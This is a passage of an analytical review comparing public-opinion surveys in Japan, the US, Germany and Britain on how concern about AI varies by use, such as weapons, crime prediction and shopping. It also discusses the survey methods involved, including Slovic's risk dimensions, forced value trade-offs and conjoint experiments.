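| Personal data | Voice and behaviour | Purchases and searches | None mentioned | Card records and camera footage |

If each of the five features adds a fixed amount to people's concern, the team would have to work out six unknowns (one per feature, plus a baseline) from four averages, and infinitely many combinations would fit exactly. For example, respondents may have been disturbed by killing or may have distrusted armies, and the weapons score would be the same either way. A larger sample would make the four averages more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations.

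The survey also described each use of AI in only one way. The team surveyed 1,029 people but used just one description of an autonomous weapon. A system that shoots down incoming missiles might have scored very differently from one that replaces soldiers in an attack.

The order of the scenarios could matter too. Kanazawa University (2022) lists crime prediction fourth, but doesn't mention randomising the order in its description of the method. If everybody read about crime prediction straight after weapons, it may have seemed mild by comparison, or some of the alarm about weapons may have carried over. Either effect would distort the measured difference in concern between those two uses.

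### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied which features make a technology frightening by asking laypeople to rate hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides on many characteristics. Most of those ratings reduced to two dimensions, which Slovic described in the journal *Science* in 1987. "Dread" combines a lack of control with fatal or catastrophic consequences and an unfair distribution of harm. "Unknown risk", or unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how much they wanted its risk reduced. The Octagon's answer scale measures how much more care people think a use of AI needs, which is quite close to how much they want its risk reduced.

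The team did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, so any placement of the four scenarios on these dimensions is an interpretation. Weapons would rank high on both. Crime prediction would be unfamiliar and cause a fair amount of dread, since a wrong prediction could lead to someone losing their freedom. The AI singer would be unfamiliar but cause little dread, and shopping recommendations would rank low on both.

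This explains why weapons ranked worst and shopping best in Japan, but it explains the middle of the ranking less well. It implies that crime prediction should have worried people more than the singer, yet Japanese respondents in the ELSI survey disagreed with the two almost equally. Americans even objected to the singer slightly more than to weapons. Perhaps they dread autonomous weapons less, or perhaps they see enough benefit to accept the dread, and a map of risk alone can't show which.

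### Japan since 2020

Yokoyama later helped to measure dread directly in a web survey of 1,000 Tokyo residents aged 20 to 69, reported in *Public Perceptions of the AI system to Support Evacuation* (Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran from 1 to 5 December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents rated ten uses of AI, each described in a single line, on questions about danger, ethics, benefit and regulation. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the two most worried answers out of five.

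| Use of AI | Dangerous | Ethical problem | Causes discrimination | Likely to leak personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by face scan | 49.3 | 34.9 | 26.5 | 57.6 |
| Assessing job applicants | 34.9 | 46.1 | 42.6 | 51.1 |
| Predicting reoffending | 28.7 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 49.9 |
| Recommending products | 22.3 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 45.9 |
| Suggesting evacuation routes | 14.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 23.1 |

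People thought paying by face scan was much more dangerous than predicting reoffending, but less of an ethical problem. This is good evidence that the kind of worry depends on the use, because a general dislike of AI would raise both kinds of worry together. One plausible reason is that anybody can lose money through a payment system, while most respondents have no criminal record and would see an unfair prediction as someone else's problem.

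The evacuation system doesn't fit well with the idea that people worry more when the possible harm is more severe. It would guide people through floods and tsunamis, where a wrong route could kill them, yet respondents worried about it least of the ten uses. Yoneyama and colleagues think people expect too much of it. No system can detect every blocked road or collapsed slope in time, and respondents didn't claim to understand this one especially well. Perhaps people respond to a system's purpose, and so fear one meant to save lives less than one meant to kill, even if both could kill by mistake.

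The researchers also drew a map modelled on Slovic's. Its two axes, "dread" and "ethical issues", account for about 80% of the variation in the answers they analysed. They left out the question on how well people understood each system, their closest measure of unfamiliarity, because they found it hard to interpret, so the map doesn't test Slovic's second dimension. The map may also be fragile, because each question was almost perfectly predictable from the other eight. This hardly ever happens with individual answers but is expected if the researchers analysed ten averages, one per system.

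Two of the ten uses, recommending products and predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend, resemble Octagon scenarios. Product recommendations again caused much less ethical concern than the crime-related use. The figures can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2020, because the question was different and predicting reoffending is narrower than monitoring the whole population. The list included neither weapons nor a revived singer. The closest use to the singer was a tool for generating videos and images, which 34.6% considered an ethical problem. Only 53.3% of respondents had heard of generative AI, so even this survey measured public opinion at an early stage.

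More recent Japanese figures mostly concern AI as a whole. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, using data from Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025, finds that people in Japan are about as pessimistic about AI as people in several Western countries. It compares the government's promotion of AI with its promotion of the My Number identity card, which the government pushed ahead with despite persistent public criticism. If some of the pessimism comes from distrust of digital policy in general, that distrust would affect people's views of many uses of AI. The Tokyo survey gives this explanation some support, since 36.6% of respondents distrusted government bodies to manage the risks of AI, compared with 30.3% for companies and 25.8% for universities.

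None of these figures updates the Octagon's finding on weapons, which describes opinion in Japan in September 2020 and not necessarily in late 2026.

### Wider surveys in other countries

An American survey from spring 2021 seems at first to contradict the Octagon result. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues asked 3,524 adults about six uses of AI: predictive policing, automated labour, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. Each person judged three. For each use, a two-sentence text gave one argument in favour and one against, which made it more balanced than the Japanese scenarios.

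The public's support for using and governing AI was "largely similar across contexts". Careless answers can hide differences between contexts, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed inattentive respondents. People distinguished somewhat between uses. They were wary of weapons, recommendations and predictive policing, and more supportive of government regulation for weapons and crime prediction than for other uses.

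The conflict with the Octagon results probably comes largely from a difference between countries. In the ELSI survey, average agreement spanned 0.63 points across the four uses in the United States, compared with 0.99 in Japan. Americans distinguished less between uses even when they read the Japanese team's own texts.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a course in AI, and the students' views varied much more with the use than the public's did. The students overwhelmingly supported medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and automated labour, but shared the public's wariness about the other three. Perhaps people need to know a fair amount about a technology before they can distinguish between its uses. But the students were also younger and richer than the public, and 81% of them were male, so knowledge may not be the reason.

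Older Japanese respondents were more worried in every Octagon scenario. Older Americans were less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Older people's lack of experience with AI can't by itself explain that reversal. Attitudes to the police and the armed forces probably matter as well.

The American study is also the best evidence on disposition. The researchers measured four general values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Their statistical model explained 13% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit from AI, and 27% when it let these values influence attitudes directly. Each value mostly shifted support in the same direction whatever the use.

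#### Seventy-one statements in Germany

To get round the problem of having one text per use, a survey can include many more texts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 short predictions for the next ten years. Each person rated a random 15 for personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100, where a positive number means high risk, high benefit or a favourable view. These four statements come closest to the Octagon scenarios:

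| "In 10 years, AI…" | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |
| creates valuable works of art that are traded for money | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 45.8 | 4.1 | −21.9 |
| prevents crimes | 15.3 | 25.1 | 11.5 |

Warfare was among the most disliked of all 71 statements, which agrees with the Octagon. The last two rows show how much wording can affect ratings. Crime prediction prevents crimes by supervising people's behaviour, but Germans liked preventing crimes and disliked supervising behaviour, a gap of 33 points. The Octagon text mentioned both, so its score depends partly on which one a respondent focused on.

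Brauner and colleagues found that risk and benefit together predict the average value of a statement almost exactly, explaining 96.5% of the variation. Leaving out one small and statistically insignificant term, their formula is

value ≈ 1.2 + 0.67 × benefit − 0.49 × risk.

This gives about −47 for warfare, and roughly two-thirds of the dislike comes from risk. It gives about −19 for art, which people considered fairly safe, so all of the dislike comes from the belief that AI art is useless. The Octagon has no question about benefit, so someone who found a singing replica pointless but harmless had no good way to say so, except perhaps under the theme of human values.

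The fit is nearly perfect partly because it uses averages, which smooth out disagreement between individuals. People answering quickly may also barely distinguish benefit from value, so the formula describes the pattern of their answers better than it describes how they reach them.

Germans who felt more prepared to deal with AI saw less risk in it, whereas in Japan better-informed people were more worried in some scenarios or on some themes. The German researchers asked people to rate their own readiness, while the Japanese team probably gave participants a quiz. The results may differ because feeling confident makes people less worried about AI, while knowing its faults makes them more worried.

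#### Eight uses in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, has the strongest sample of these studies. The researchers invited people at random from a panel whose members were also chosen at random. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents gave their views on eight uses of AI.

Police facial recognition and systems that assess claims for welfare benefits both involve the state and personal data. Yet 39% of people were concerned about the police use and 59% about the welfare use, and on balance people saw facial recognition as beneficial. State power and personal data therefore don't determine how concerned people are about a use. Who might suffer from a mistake seems to matter, since 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition.

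Familiarity doesn't clearly explain the differences either. Driverless cars were the least popular of the eight uses, although 93% of people had heard of them. But hearing about a technology is different from using it every day, as most people do with shopping recommendations.

Another comparison uses the same technology and changes only the task. About 67% of people had used or were open to using chatbots such as ChatGPT to search for answers and recommendations, but only 53% for help with job applications. This comparison isolates the effect of context better than any between weapons and shopping, though it measures willingness to use a tool, not ethical concern.

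Concern about welfare assessments also rose quickly, from 44% in the previous survey, in 2022/23, to 59% about two years later. According to NatCen, the research centre whose panel supplied the respondents, opinions also differ by politics, but not for every use. For example, 52% of people on the left and 50% on the right saw faster access to support as a key benefit of mental health chatbots.

### Making people choose between values

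Respondents in the Octagon survey could ask for more care on all eight themes at once. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) made people choose between ethical values. They surveyed a census-matched sample of 743 Americans, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI, and analysed the 1,263 who passed their attention checks. They asked about four uses of AI: diagnosing disease, predicting whether a loan applicant will repay, matching advertisements to viewers and recommending films. They shuffled the order of the scenarios and the questions.

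Participants first rated how important values such as privacy and fairness were in a given use of AI. They then considered conflicts between priorities. In one, more accurate predictions would require more sensitive data, and participants had to say whether the developers should put performance or privacy first.

The importance ratings fit the Octagon pattern, since they varied with the use and were generally highest for medicine and lowest for films. Some varied more than others: on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, fairness was rated 0.18 lower for film recommendations than for loans, privacy only 0.08 lower, and autonomy almost the same.

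The forced choices were more stable. For most uses, most people put privacy before both performance and fairness, and safety before both autonomy and transparency. Only the preference between fairness and performance clearly reversed, with people choosing performance for medicine and films, and fairness for loans and advertising.

That split doesn't follow severity, because Jakesch and colleagues had selected medicine and loans as high-stakes uses, and advertisements and film recommendations as low-stakes ones. More likely, it arises because loans and advertisements distribute opportunities between people, so one group can lose out to another, whereas a better diagnosis or film recommendation needn't disadvantage anyone else. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing that people *weight* ethical values differently by context, and the split appeared in one conflict out of five.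 Individuals also disagreed widely. The use, the participant's group and a dozen personal characteristics together explained at most 15% of the variation in any importance rating.

Brauner and colleagues asked German respondents to choose the single most important aim in governing AI. Of the respondents, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, compared with 13.0% for transparency and 11.7% for data protection. The question was about AI as a whole, so the answers can't show whether the same people would choose differently for AI in a weapon and AI in a shop.

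### Changing one feature at a time

To find out *which* feature of a use matters, researchers have to vary the features independently. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes a way to do this called a conjoint experiment. Respondents imagine applying for a job and choose between two hiring systems, eight times over. The systems differ at random in six respects:

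- whether AI decides alone, screens applicants for a human or only makes suggestions
- how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants
- whether applicants get an explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human reviews rejections on appeal
- whether an independent auditor checks for bias.

Because the features are combined at random, the other five balance out when researchers look at one of them. In an invented example, if people chose systems with an appeal 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time, the appeal would raise a system's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points. Several of the features correspond closely to Octagon themes, such as human control, transparency and fairness. The same experiment on loans, policing and weapons would show how much people are willing to give up on one theme to gain on another,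 and whether that trade-off changes with the use.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) varies both the use of AI and the risks mentioned in the text. Its respondents read about decisions on tax, welfare or bail. Some texts describe only the benefits of AI, while others add a paragraph on a particular risk, such as the difficulty of seeing how the system reached its decision. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the use from the effect of the risks mentioned, which they couldn't do with a single text per use.

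The Octagon team could have done something similar with its sample. It could have written eight versions of the crime prediction scenario by varying whether the police or a private security firm runs the system, whether the system uses credit card records or only reports of past crimes, and whether a flagged person gets a warning or loses some freedom of movement. If each of the 1,029 respondents had rated one randomly assigned version, each feature would have split the sample into halves of about 515. On a five-point scale, a difference of a quarter of a point between the halves would have been statistically significant even if opinions were as divided as possible.

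Some features can't be varied separately from the use of AI. Nobody can write a believable scenario in which a shopping website kills people on purpose, or one in which an autonomous weapon can't kill anyone, because lethality is part of what makes something a weapon. Experiments can show how much the operator, the data or the right of appeal matters within a use, but part of the difference in concern between weapons and shopping will always come from the uses themselves.
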